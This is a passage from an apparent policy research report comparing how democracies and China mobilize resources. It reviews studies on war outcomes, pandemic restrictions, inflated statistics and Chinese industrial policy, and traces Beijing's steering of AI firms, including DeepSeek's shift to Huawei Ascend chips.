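Political scientists have argued more about which states win wars than about how much they spend on them. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, find that democracies have won about 80 percent of their wars since 1815. They argue that democracies win because elected leaders, who could lose office after a defeat, start only wars they are likely to win, and because soldiers from democratic societies fight with more initiative and better leadership. They reject the idea that bigger economies explain the record.

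In *Democracy and Victory*, Desch (2002) argues that regime type hardly matters to who wins wars. He re-counted the wars in a standard database, leaving out those he considered unfair tests. For example, he excluded wars in which one side was more than twice as strong on two of three measures, and victories that democracies owed mainly to an undemocratic ally, such as the defeat of Nazi Germany.

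| Wars since 1815 | Wars counted | Won by the more democratic side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a clear democracy | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Between a more and a less democratic side | 51 | 36 | 71% |
| "Fair fights", all | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| "Fair fights" involving a clear democracy | 9 | 6 | 67% |

*Draws do not count.*

The 21 fair fights are weak evidence both for and against a democratic advantage. If each side had an even chance, the more democratic one would win at least 12 of them about a third of the time. If it had a 71 percent chance in every war, it would still win 12 or fewer about 13 percent of the time.

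Desch's regressions have the same problem. In Reiter and Stam's full data, with no other factors included, moving from the bottom to the top of the 21-point democracy scale raises the chance of winning from about 41 to 69 percent. When Desch keeps only the fair fights and corrects what he considers errors, the effect is no longer statistically significant, but its estimated size barely changes, from 0.0359 to 0.0364 per point. It loses significance because the sample falls from 197 observations to 34, which more than doubles the margin of error.

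Desch also reports that democracy has one of the smallest effects in Reiter and Stam's fuller model, far behind terrain and military strength. This comparison is misleading because it measures the effect of one unit of each factor. One unit of democracy is a single step on the 21-point scale, while one unit of strength is the difference between having none of the two sides' combined power and having all of it.

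His argument about causes is stronger. Wealth, education and a safe location help a country both become democratic and win wars. Britain has won 81 percent of its wars since 1648, including those it fought long before it was a democracy, while France has won 58 percent.

Later studies have not settled the dispute. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, found that the democratic advantage is no longer statistically significant when draws are included. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015) proposes that democracies win because they fight in larger coalitions. Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that wealth, democracy and military strength all make victory more likely, and that stronger states tend to win whether or not they are democratic.

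Even if democracies win wars more often, this may be little evidence of how well they mobilize. Countries choose many of their wars, so researchers can't treat wars as randomly assigned. If two countries mobilize equally well, but one starts only wars it has an 80 percent chance of winning and the other accepts even odds, the first would be expected to win a much larger share of its wars.

Reiter and Stam's explanation bears on the first stage of mobilization, deciding what is needed. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, argues that elected leaders get better information because the press is free, officers earn promotion more by merit than by loyalty, and advisers can deliver bad news without fear of punishment. But he notes that leaders sometimes have to plan in secret, which prevents the open debate that would expose a bad plan,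 and that civilians who know little about military matters may accept poor advice, as Israel's government did before it invaded Lebanon in 1982. A government dealing with AI firms could have both problems, since much of the work would be secret and few officials could check what the firms told them.

*Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) reports that democracies are less likely to win long wars. This may be because easy wars tend to end quickly and the long ones are harder to win, so the finding might not mean that democracies would do badly in a long AI race.

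### Differences among autocracies

Averages for autocracies combine very different governments. Desch notes that highly authoritarian and highly democratic states have both won many wars, while states in between have tended to lose. He suggests that having a stable government may matter more than having a democratic one, because many of the states in between were changing systems.

Carter, Bernhard and Palmer (2012), in *Social Revolution, the State, and War*, argue that governments born of social revolutions should be better at mobilizing people and resources, because revolutions tend to leave stronger states behind. Social revolutions produced the Soviet Union and Communist China, but not Mussolini's Italy, which mobilized poorly in the Second World War. If they are right, an average across autocracies that includes military juntas and monarchies would understate how well a party-state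 like China can mobilize.

### How quickly governments imposed pandemic restrictions

The pandemic provides better data on speed than wars do, because researchers recorded the day each government closed schools or banned gatherings. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu et al., 2020) studied these dates in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Most members adopted similar restrictions within about two weeks in March 2020, largely by following one another. Countries with stronger democratic institutions reacted more slowly and were more influenced by what other countries did. The sample contains no party-states, so the study compares stronger democracies with weaker ones.

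*Rights and Deaths* (Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski, 2020) compared a wider range of governments and also found that democracies tended to act later. It links the delay to the value democracies place on the rights they would have to suspend.

Together these studies are fairly good evidence that less democratic governments issued orders faster. However, a government can close schools by announcement, without designing or building anything, so the dates measure the first stages of mobilization and are weak evidence about conversion or delivery. The dates also start too late to include the three weeks that Chinese officials lost in Wuhan. Countries that the virus reached later had more warning, which could make their governments look faster than they were.

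Speed did not guarantee good results. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky et al., 2022) used a model to estimate infections and death rates in 177 countries up to September 2021, because many official counts were unreliable. Countries that had scored well on preparedness indices compiled before the pandemic did no better than others. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and, above all, one another. If the link is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40 percent.

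Trust varies widely among democracies, so regime type doesn't reliably predict it. People in authoritarian states may also be afraid to say in a survey that they distrust the government. The study is exploratory and left most of the variation in infection rates unexplained. Still, the result suggests that a government's orders may be less effective if the people who have to carry them out don't trust the government.

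### Exaggerated growth and lights at night

False reporting could affect both a government's decisions and researchers' data. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martínez (2022) measured it by comparing changes in night-time light, recorded by satellites, with official GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Lights usually get brighter as an economy grows, and a government can't easily fake them.

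Martínez found that more authoritarian countries reported more economic growth for the same increase in night-time light, which suggests that they exaggerate their growth. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. At that rate, a country whose economy grew by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent.

The pattern remained when Martínez accounted for many differences, such as those in industry or income, that could also affect how much light an economy produces. It was also stronger where governments had more reason to exaggerate and fewer checks on doing so. This makes manipulation the most likely explanation, though the 35 percent is an average and doesn't measure how much any one government exaggerates.

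After ten years of small exaggerations, the economy in the example would have grown by 48 percent, but its government would have reported 69 percent, making official GDP about 14 percent too high. If the country spent 10 percent of its true GDP on the military, the official share would be about 8.7 percent. Studies that measure military effort as a share of GDP may therefore understate it in autocracies, unless those governments also misreport their military budgets.

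The study does not show whether dictators are deceived by their subordinates or know the true numbers and deceive only the public. Deceiving only the public would do less harm to mobilization. Researchers can't tell from published GDP which is happening, but they have looked for false reports within China's bureaucracy.

### Applying these results to AI firms

No dataset records how quickly governments have redirected technology companies. To build one, researchers would need to know when each government made its request and when the firm agreed, started work and delivered a usable system. They would also need to include refused requests and failed projects, which companies and governments often keep secret in both democracies and autocracies.

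Even with a complete record, it would be hard to isolate the effect of regime type, because nearly all frontier AI firms are American or Chinese. Data on a hundred requests to such firms would still mostly be a comparison of two countries. Desch raises a milder form of this problem with the data on wars, where Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56 percent of the cases involving the most democratic states. Comparing firms within one country avoids the problem, because they all face the same government but differ in how closely the state directs them.

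## Studies of Chinese firms and officials under state direction

Economists and political scientists have compared Chinese firms and local governments with one another to test three common arguments that state direction slows a party-state down: that it damages innovation, encourages false reports and makes officials afraid to act. Other studies have found that working for the state helped some Chinese AI firms.

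This research can show what closer state direction does inside China, but not whether a liberal-market state would have done better. There is also little of it for such a large subject. *Industrial policy and technology linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes systematic study of China's industrial policy as "still in its infancy".

### Subsidies and productivity

Since 2007, companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen have had to disclose the subsidies they receive. The total rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) compared these subsidies with each firm's total factor productivity, which they estimated from its sales and use of workers, assets and materials. They then tracked each firm to see whether its productivity rose after a larger subsidy.

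Productivity fell slightly as subsidies rose. A firm whose subsidies doubled every year for three years would end up an estimated 2 percent less productive. Even subsidies for research and development (R&D) did not raise productivity or R&D spending. Employment rose a little in the year of a subsidy, but most of the gain disappeared the next year, so some firms may have hired people to qualify. Many firms also pay brokers to find subsidies and fill in the forms, and they can collect the money without changing their plans.

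The subsidies may not have caused the decline, because officials may have been propping up firms that were already in trouble. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive.

*Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) comes closer to isolating cause and effect. Branstetter and Li studied 1,657 listed manufacturers and counted 718 as beneficiaries of the Made in China 2025 plan because their annual reports mentioned the plan. They compared how these firms changed after the first mention with how the others changed over the same years. The beneficiaries' innovation subsidies rose by about 20 percent relative to the other firms', and their R&D spending rose by almost half a percentage point of sales, from an average of just under 4 percent. Productivity and profits showed no clear change.

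However, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It estimated a productivity gain of 1 percent, with a margin of error from a 2 percent loss to a gain of almost 5 percent. The patent results are weak evidence because the favored firms' Chinese patents were already growing faster before the plan reached them. The comparison would also miss any benefits that spread to the other firms, for example through better suppliers. The study's results are therefore compatible with the finding that China met its goals in about half of the plan's industries.

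Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, found that subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced firms' economic performance. A government in a race might accept that tradeoff, but the cost across the economy could be large. Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), in *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund paper, estimate that subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. In their model, sending resources to the wrong firms lowers economy-wide productivity by about 1.2 percent.

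The studies of firms listed in mainland China leave out most of the companies that matter for frontier AI. Alibaba and Tencent are listed elsewhere, and DeepSeek is not publicly traded.

### Whether private fund managers want government money

Beijing could also mobilize firms by investing in them. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) tested how attractive government investment is to the managers of Chinese venture capital and private equity funds, who raise money from large investors and put it into growing companies.

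In late 2019, 688 fund managers each rated 20 invented investor profiles from 1 to 10. The investors' size, location and government ties varied at random, so the effect of each feature could be measured separately. Zero2IPO, the data company that ran the survey, promised to use the ratings to introduce managers to real investors, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

| Feature of the investor | Change in rating |
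|---|---|
| Any government tie | −0.11 |
| Tie to the central government | −0.33 |
| Tie to a provincial government | −0.11 |
| Tie to a local government | +0.11 |
| Has invested at least 1 billion yuan in such funds | +0.15 |

*The average rating was 6.4. The result for local governments could easily be due to chance.*

Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid a government tie. But the difference in ratings was small, at 0.11 points, when ratings typically varied by about two points. The dislike came entirely from privately owned funds and was strongest among those with the best results. Managers' main complaint about government investors was political interference in their decisions. The dislike did not extend to local governments, perhaps because they can offer permits and tax breaks.

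In a parallel survey, 312 investors rated a fund 0.65 points higher if it already had government money. So although good managers would rather avoid the state, its money may help attract other investors, which could be useful to a government trying to fund an AI project quickly.

Government funds may also change which companies get started. ECGI's *The hidden tradeoff in public venture capital* summarizes a study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years. In that study, the funds increased early-stage investment but appeared to reduce the total number of new firms, possibly because entrepreneurs in less favored industries found it harder to compete.

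The ratings given by managers in the experiment suggest that the best private firms expect interference to hurt their work and are most wary of the central government, which would presumably run a national AI mobilization. The ratings don't measure how long compliance would take, because the managers were free to turn an investor down, unlike a firm under orders.

### Startups after the technology crackdown

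In February 2021, during its crackdown on technology companies, China issued antitrust rules for online platforms. *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) compares 41 industries where Alibaba, Tencent and four other giants had a strong presence with 127 where they did not. If the giants had been crowding out smaller rivals, restraining them should have helped startups.

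Instead, over the following year, monthly investments fell by about 23 percent in the exposed industries relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by about 17 percent, according to the researchers' summary, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. Early-stage funding fell most. The researchers think investors had become unsure which business models the government would allow.

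These figures probably reflect more than the antitrust rules. In July 2021 China also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and education was one of the exposed industries. The year before the rules was also unusual because the pandemic had pushed people online.

The damage would also look bigger if investors moved money from one industry to another. Suppose two groups of industries each get 100 investments a month, and investors then move ten from the exposed group to the other. The exposed group now gets 90 and the other 110, or 18 percent fewer for the exposed group, although the total has not changed. Rong and colleagues report that investors did not simply take their money abroad, but investors could still have moved it within China.

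The study also provides little evidence about AI. An earlier draft, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023), excludes from its main analysis the industries that Made in China 2025 favored, which include advanced information technology. A Leiden University lecturer writing for DigiChina points out that the campaign hardly touched chips, robotics or business software, and that venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. If investors were moving from shopping apps to chips, the state had redirected private capital within a year without ordering anyone to invest, which is a kind of mobilization. But entrepreneurs may also have learned that the government can crack down on an industry it once praised, which could discourage AI founders too.

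### False reports from local officials

Research inside China's bureaucracy comes closer than satellite images of night-time lights to showing whether rulers are deceived about growth. Beijing has relied heavily on GDP growth to judge local leaders. Nian (2023) notes in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* that the central government has few other sources, such as a critical press, to check what those leaders report.

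*Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014) compared Chinese provinces' reported GDP growth with their growth in electricity use and production. The two normally move together, but GDP gets more public attention, so ambitious officials have more reason to inflate it. The gap between GDP growth and electricity growth widened in years when a province changed leaders and promotions were at stake. This is consistent with manipulation, although a new leader might also change the local economy in ways that affect electricity use. Provinces also report growth just above their official target far more often than just below it (Good Authority, *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable*).

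Senior officials have long known that official economic figures can be unreliable. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then in charge of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made". According to a leaked cable, he preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. A decade later, Liaoning's governor admitted that local governments there had inflated their revenue figures from 2011 to 2014.

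China's statistics bureau corrects local reports before it publishes national GDP. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2019) checked these corrections against tax records and other figures that are harder for local officials to fake. The corrections seem to have been accurate until about 2008. Local exaggeration then grew, but the corrections did not keep up, so national growth was overstated by nearly 2 percentage points a year. Beijing therefore knew that local officials were exaggerating, but it apparently lost track of how much.

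The clearest test comes from air pollution. Local staff in China used to report the readings, but in the 2010s the country installed automatic monitors that sent data straight to the central government. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch, which happened on different days in different cities. Reported levels of fine dust jumped by 35 percent and stayed higher. The air can't have become dirtier on exactly those days, so the earlier reports had been about a quarter too low. Honest mistakes would have made some readings too high and others too low.

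The monitors worked because a machine can measure dust. A ministry could use the same approach to check how many chips a lab is running, or could test a finished model itself. It would find it much harder to check a lab's claim that its next training run will succeed. Beijing can also ask people it trusts. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, found evidence that informal channels partly replace official growth reports. Such contacts might work well for checking a handful of AI labs, but would be less useful for thousands of factories.

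### Officials who avoid decisions

Fear can also keep officials from acting. When Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, he began an anticorruption campaign that sent inspection teams to local governments across the country. The teams arrived at different times for reasons that had little to do with local conditions, so researchers could measure the effect of the inspections.

In *Frightened Mandarins*, Wang matched the inspections from 2012 to 2017 with more than 545,000 land auctions. After inspectors arrived, local land officials proposed fewer and smaller areas for development each month. Honest officials had reason to be cautious too, because many relied on technically forbidden shortcuts, such as borrowing from one project's budget to finish a more urgent one. The inspectors checked for broken rules as well as bribes, so the safest response was to do less.

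Wang used arrest records and unusual land prices to test whether the slowdown happened because corrupt officials had stopped selling land for bribes, and found this unlikely. That conclusion depends on how well those measures capture corruption, which people try to hide. The area of land that officials propose also measures only how active they are, and some of those projects may have been better left undone. The effect is not unique to party-states, since Wang cites similar problems with anticorruption efforts in New York and New South Wales, though he expects them to be worse under authoritarian rule.

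A commentary in Hong Kong Free Press (2016) described the same caution with public investment. Beijing had approved trillions of yuan in projects to stimulate the economy, but local officials were slow to spend the money because they feared the political risk. If this was common, quick decisions by the central government could still take a long time to carry out.

The campaign may also have made it harder to recruit good officials. SCCEI's *The Impact of Anticorruption Enforcement on China's Entry-Level Civil Servants*, a Stanford research brief, reports that for each additional senior official investigated in a province, that year's recruits there had 19 to 25 percent fewer significant achievements in college. The researchers think able candidates went elsewhere once they could no longer expect to supplement their low salaries informally. The offices that judge AI projects would feel the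 effect only gradually, as new recruits replace retiring staff.

But the same campaign seems to have improved the choice of firms to support. Fang, Lerner, Wu and Zhang (2018), in *Corruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation*, found that subsidies afterwards went more often to firms that had innovated efficiently and depended less on spending associated with bribery. Tight supervision may therefore slow routine approvals but also make it harder for weak, well-connected firms to win contracts.

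### What AI firms gained from police contracts

The best evidence that the Chinese state can speed up AI development comes from facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied companies that supplied facial-recognition software to local police. A company with a police contract could often train its software on surveillance video that no private customer could provide.

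To separate the value of the data from that of the money and prestige, the researchers compared contracts with police forces that had many cameras to contracts with forces that had few. Both kinds of contract brought in revenue, but only the first came with a lot of video. Companies that won the data-rich contracts later released substantially more commercial software, for customers such as shops, and more government software too, so the state's demand didn't simply pull engineers away from the private market.

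*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combines nearly three million government contracts with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and later protests were smaller or rarer where they had bought more of it. To test this, the researchers looked at weather that tends to bring people onto the streets, and found that it led to less unrest in places with more of the technology than in places with less. Companies that won government contracts released about 49 percent more software in the following two years than before, with no noticeable harm to companies without contracts.

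These studies count software releases, which are a poor measure of quality. The companies also wanted the work, so the results don't show what happens when a firm would rather refuse. Facial recognition suits the Chinese state unusually well because the police own the best data. Large language models learn mostly from text and code, and the police have no comparable supply of either. To help a frontier lab in the same way, a government would have to offer something else the lab lacks, most obviously chips.

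A democracy could also share public data with companies, for example from its hospitals or tax offices, though privacy law would often limit this. China has shown that a party-state can help AI firms by being a customer with something valuable to offer, which is different from acting quickly because it can give orders.

### Trying policies in a few places first

Chinese leaders often test a policy in several cities or provinces before extending it nationwide. This could give a party-state some of the benefits of decentralized choice, since places can try different methods and the center can adopt the best one. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected more than 600 such trials since 1980.

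More than 80 percent of the trials favored places that were richer than average. Local politicians also put extra money and effort into the trials, because success could help their careers. When Beijing extended the policies nationwide, other places could not match that effort. The central government did not fully allow for either bias, so it expected too much of the policies it adopted.

Suppose a ministry tests an AI system for detecting intrusions at water utilities in three wealthy cities. The mayors assign their best engineers, and the system catches 90 percent of attacks. In a poor county with one overworked technician, it might catch half. The ministry would have introduced the system quickly but been slow to learn that it didn't work well everywhere. Elected politicians also like successful pilots, and without a similar study of democracies it is hard to say whether China's bias is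 unusually large.

### From peacetime efficiency to speed in an emergency

Almost all of these studies measure how well China's system works in ordinary times, and the long-term effects they find may hardly matter over two months. If past subsidies make a firm 2 percent less productive, a 60-day job takes it about one day longer. Avoiding two weeks of bargaining would more than make up for that. In a race lasting years, the losses add up, and fewer startups make fewer independent attempts to find undiscovered methods.

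False reports can do damage much sooner. If a lab exaggerated its spare chips by 35 percent, training that officials expected to take 25 days would take about 34, and they might have chosen a different lab had they known. Officials may also have less time to check such claims in an emergency, although senior leaders would watch a few firms more closely than they normally watch thousands of local governments.

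The effect of officials' fear of punishment is harder to predict. Land officials held back because the inspectors punished rule-breaking more than delay. In an emergency, Beijing could punish delay instead, and the same officials might act quickly, perhaps before knowing whether the plan would work. Wuhan's officials suppressed bad news in early January 2020 and had opened makeshift hospitals by early February.

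Of these studies, *AI-tocracy* comes closest to measuring speed in an emergency. It found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology within about three months of an episode of unrest. That is fairly quick for public purchasing, but the companies already had a product and were eager to sell it. No study has yet measured how long a Chinese AI firm takes to comply with an urgent order that would cost it money.

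## How China has steered its AI firms, 2020 to 2026

The best evidence of how quickly Chinese AI firms comply comes from the government's dealings with technology companies since 2020. Several episodes have public dates, so we can time at least some of the four stages.

### Powers over firms

The National Defense Mobilization Law, which took effect in July 2010, is one of two laws that come up in most arguments that Beijing can commandeer an AI company. If the legislature declares a mobilization because of a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security, the state may requisition civilian property, which would plainly include a lab's data center. Companies have a duty to hand the property over, and the state must return what it borrows and pay for direct losses. China has not declared a mobilization under this law, so nobody knows how quickly officials could take over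 a computing cluster and put it to use.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organization and citizen, even outside an emergency, to assist intelligence work and keep secret what they learn from it. Because of that secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether an intelligence agency has ever used the law to get a model or its data from an AI firm.

The powers that Chinese officials have visibly used on technology firms are ordinary ones, including antitrust law, financial regulation, and reviews of cybersecurity and foreign investment. Since August 2023, companies have also had to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering them to the public. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Registration lets the state block a service's deployment, but it doesn't help the state get a firm to build anything.

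The Communist Party also has a presence inside firms. Its constitution calls for a party cell wherever at least three members work, but in most private companies the cell has no formal vote on business decisions. The state can gain more influence by buying a small stake. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

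Chinese officials often steer AI firms by phone or in meetings, telling a company what they would prefer without issuing a written order. This is quick to do and easy to reverse, but it leaves researchers with little evidence except leaks to journalists. Most of what is known about Beijing's instructions on AI chips comes from such leaks.

### Stopping Ant and punishing Alibaba

On October 24, 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's financial regulators at a conference in Shanghai. Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, was due to list its shares on November 5, in an offering that Lin values at $37 billion. Regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, ten days after the speech. The speech may not have been the only cause, because regulators were already worried about Ant's lending business.

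On December 24, 2020, the market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Alibaba. It fined the company $2.75 billion 107 days later, on April 10, 2021, and Alibaba accepted the penalty. The US Justice Department had sued Google over its search monopoly four days before Ma's speech. Google contested the case, and the court did not decide on remedies until September 2025.

In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration moved even faster against Didi, a ride-hailing company that also develops driverless cars. It announced a review two days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app two days after that. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023.

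These cases show that a party-state can get a firm to stop doing something within days. But stopping requires no new equipment or skills, so it largely skips the conversion and delivery stages. Regulators' effort to restructure Ant and put its lending under bank-style supervision took far longer, ending with a final fine in July 2023, 32 months after the company's listing was suspended. The campaign coincided with a drop in startup investment that economists later measured.

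### Chatbot rules that firms helped to soften

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI. The draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data and gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, though no developer could have guaranteed meeting either requirement.

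In the final version, released in July, the government asked companies to take effective measures to improve their data, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted models that a company did not offer to the public. Lin attributes the softening to industry pressure. The government also had its own reasons, since the economy was weak and officials did not want to fall further behind the United States. Companies had more say than the usual picture of Chinese command suggests, and the state got workable rules within three months partly because officials listened to them.

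The approval process still slowed deployment. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until August 31. The company spent those five and a half months testing it with invited users and business customers, so not all of the time was lost.

### Manus and control over exit

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel on its own. Its Chinese founders moved the company's headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced in early January 2026 that it would look into the deal, and in April regulators ordered Meta and Manus to unwind it. According to Lin, this was the first time Beijing had used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed acquisition.

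Four months is quick for such an order. The United States ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business in August 2020, and a deal did not close until January 2026. However, separating two companies is harder than ordering them to separate. Meta had months to learn how the product worked, and a regulator cannot remove the knowledge engineers have gained.

China's control over whether labs can exit may help it mobilize them later, because it can still give orders to a lab that stays Chinese. But that control may also reduce the number of labs worth mobilizing. Lin thinks every Chinese founder building for foreign markets now expects the state to take an interest eventually. A founder who expects that could start the company abroad.

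### Moving DeepSeek to Chinese chips

None of these episodes required a firm to build something difficult that it would not otherwise have built. The closest case is Beijing's effort to move AI companies from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones, especially Huawei's Ascend series. DeepSeek is the best-documented example.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model; officials then encourage it to use Huawei chips |
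| February 2025 | Huawei's cloud business offers R1 to customers on Ascend chips |
| Mid-2025 | DeepSeek tries to train its next model on Ascend chips and returns to Nvidia |
| September 2025 | Regulators tell large firms to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for China |
| By June 2026 | DeepSeek has optimized its V4 model to run on Ascend chips |
| September 2026 | News emerges that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips |
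| December 2026 | DeepSeek announces substantial live traffic on Ascend chips |

This history depends on the difference between training a model and inference, which is running the finished model to answer users. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. Inference can be split among smaller groups of chips that work separately, so a fault affects fewer requests.

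Huawei's cloud business and a Chinese startup, SiliconFlow, offered inference for DeepSeek's R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips 12 days after the model's release. Nobody had to be persuaded, because both companies wanted the business and the model was free to download.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The newspaper attributed the failure to unstable chips, slow connections between them and inferior software. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, similarly describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

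News reports had led people to expect DeepSeek's next major model around May 2025, and V4 was available by early June 2026, so the failed training delayed it by at most about a year. The delay was probably much shorter, because DeepSeek had never announced a date, released several improved models in between, and was also reportedly slow to prepare its data.

Chinese officials also pressed the whole industry to avoid certain American chips. In August 2025 they discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. In September the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another such chip. By June 2026, Lin writes, Beijing was blocking purchases of advanced American chips that Chinese companies could have bought legally.

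Firms complied only partly. Lin reports that Chinese firms built smuggling networks in Southeast Asia and the Middle East to get restricted chips, and some companies trained models in foreign data centers with Nvidia hardware. They had a reason to, since a lab that switched to weaker chips before its rivals did would fall behind.

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek planned to put at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), the company meant to use them for inference and had no current plans to train on them. Сизов's *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story, notes that Huawei had designed the chip for training as well. DeepSeek therefore still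 depended on Nvidia for training, the harder task, more than a year and a half after officials began encouraging the switch to Huawei chips.

At the end of September, DeepSeek released versions of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. On December 1 it announced that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures for two hours of operation, in which users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first part of an answer and then received about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Those speeds are good enough for a commercial service, but DeepSeek supplied the figures itself and did not disclose what share of its traffic ran on Huawei chips. The same software also supports Nvidia's chips.

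This announcement came about 22 months after the first encouragement in early 2025 and a little under 15 months after the instructions of September 2025. Both figures are upper limits on the time DeepSeek needed to get inference running, because the service may have been running before the company described it. They also measure different things, since the encouragement left DeepSeek free to keep Nvidia as its main supplier, while the later instructions reduced that choice.

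DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to work with Huawei, so the case isn't a clean test of obedience. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade in which Huawei needs a leading lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek needs compute it cannot buy elsewhere. They consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei in 2027 or 2028. If so, the full switch will have taken two to three years, even with a willing firm and strong official backing.

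DeepSeek may also have been unusually slow to train on domestic chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese AI chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese firms can train large models on domestic chips when they have to, and DeepSeek is held back by the extra cost and trouble. In a crisis that cut off foreign chips, labs might then adapt faster than DeepSeek's record suggests.

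### Export controls and state direction

Even a lab that wants Huawei's chips may have to wait for them. According to Сизов, shortages of parts such as high-end memory would limit production of Huawei's 950DT to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026, and filling DeepSeek's order could take more than a year. Huawei also has other customers to supply. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had postponed its plans to sell AI chips around the world.

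Beijing could get DeepSeek its chips sooner by telling Huawei to supply it first, as American officials did with steel and copper in the war. But 160,000 chips would be a large part of a year's production, so other labs would have to wait longer. There is no public sign that Beijing has given Huawei such an instruction.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, shows the extent of the shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity for Epoch AI from satellite images. They counted the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to work out how much power the computers inside could draw. They then estimated which Huawei chips would have filled the space, based on when each building opened and what Huawei was selling about four months earlier.

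By November 2026, three of the four main AI buildings at Horinger were running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together they have about as much compute as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is roughly 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, and Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

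Horinger is likely among the largest Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined, with only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. It has enough electricity and money. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its cost at $6.4 billion and projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Ascend 950s would be about the size Horinger is now. It would match some 80,000 H100s, since an Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100.

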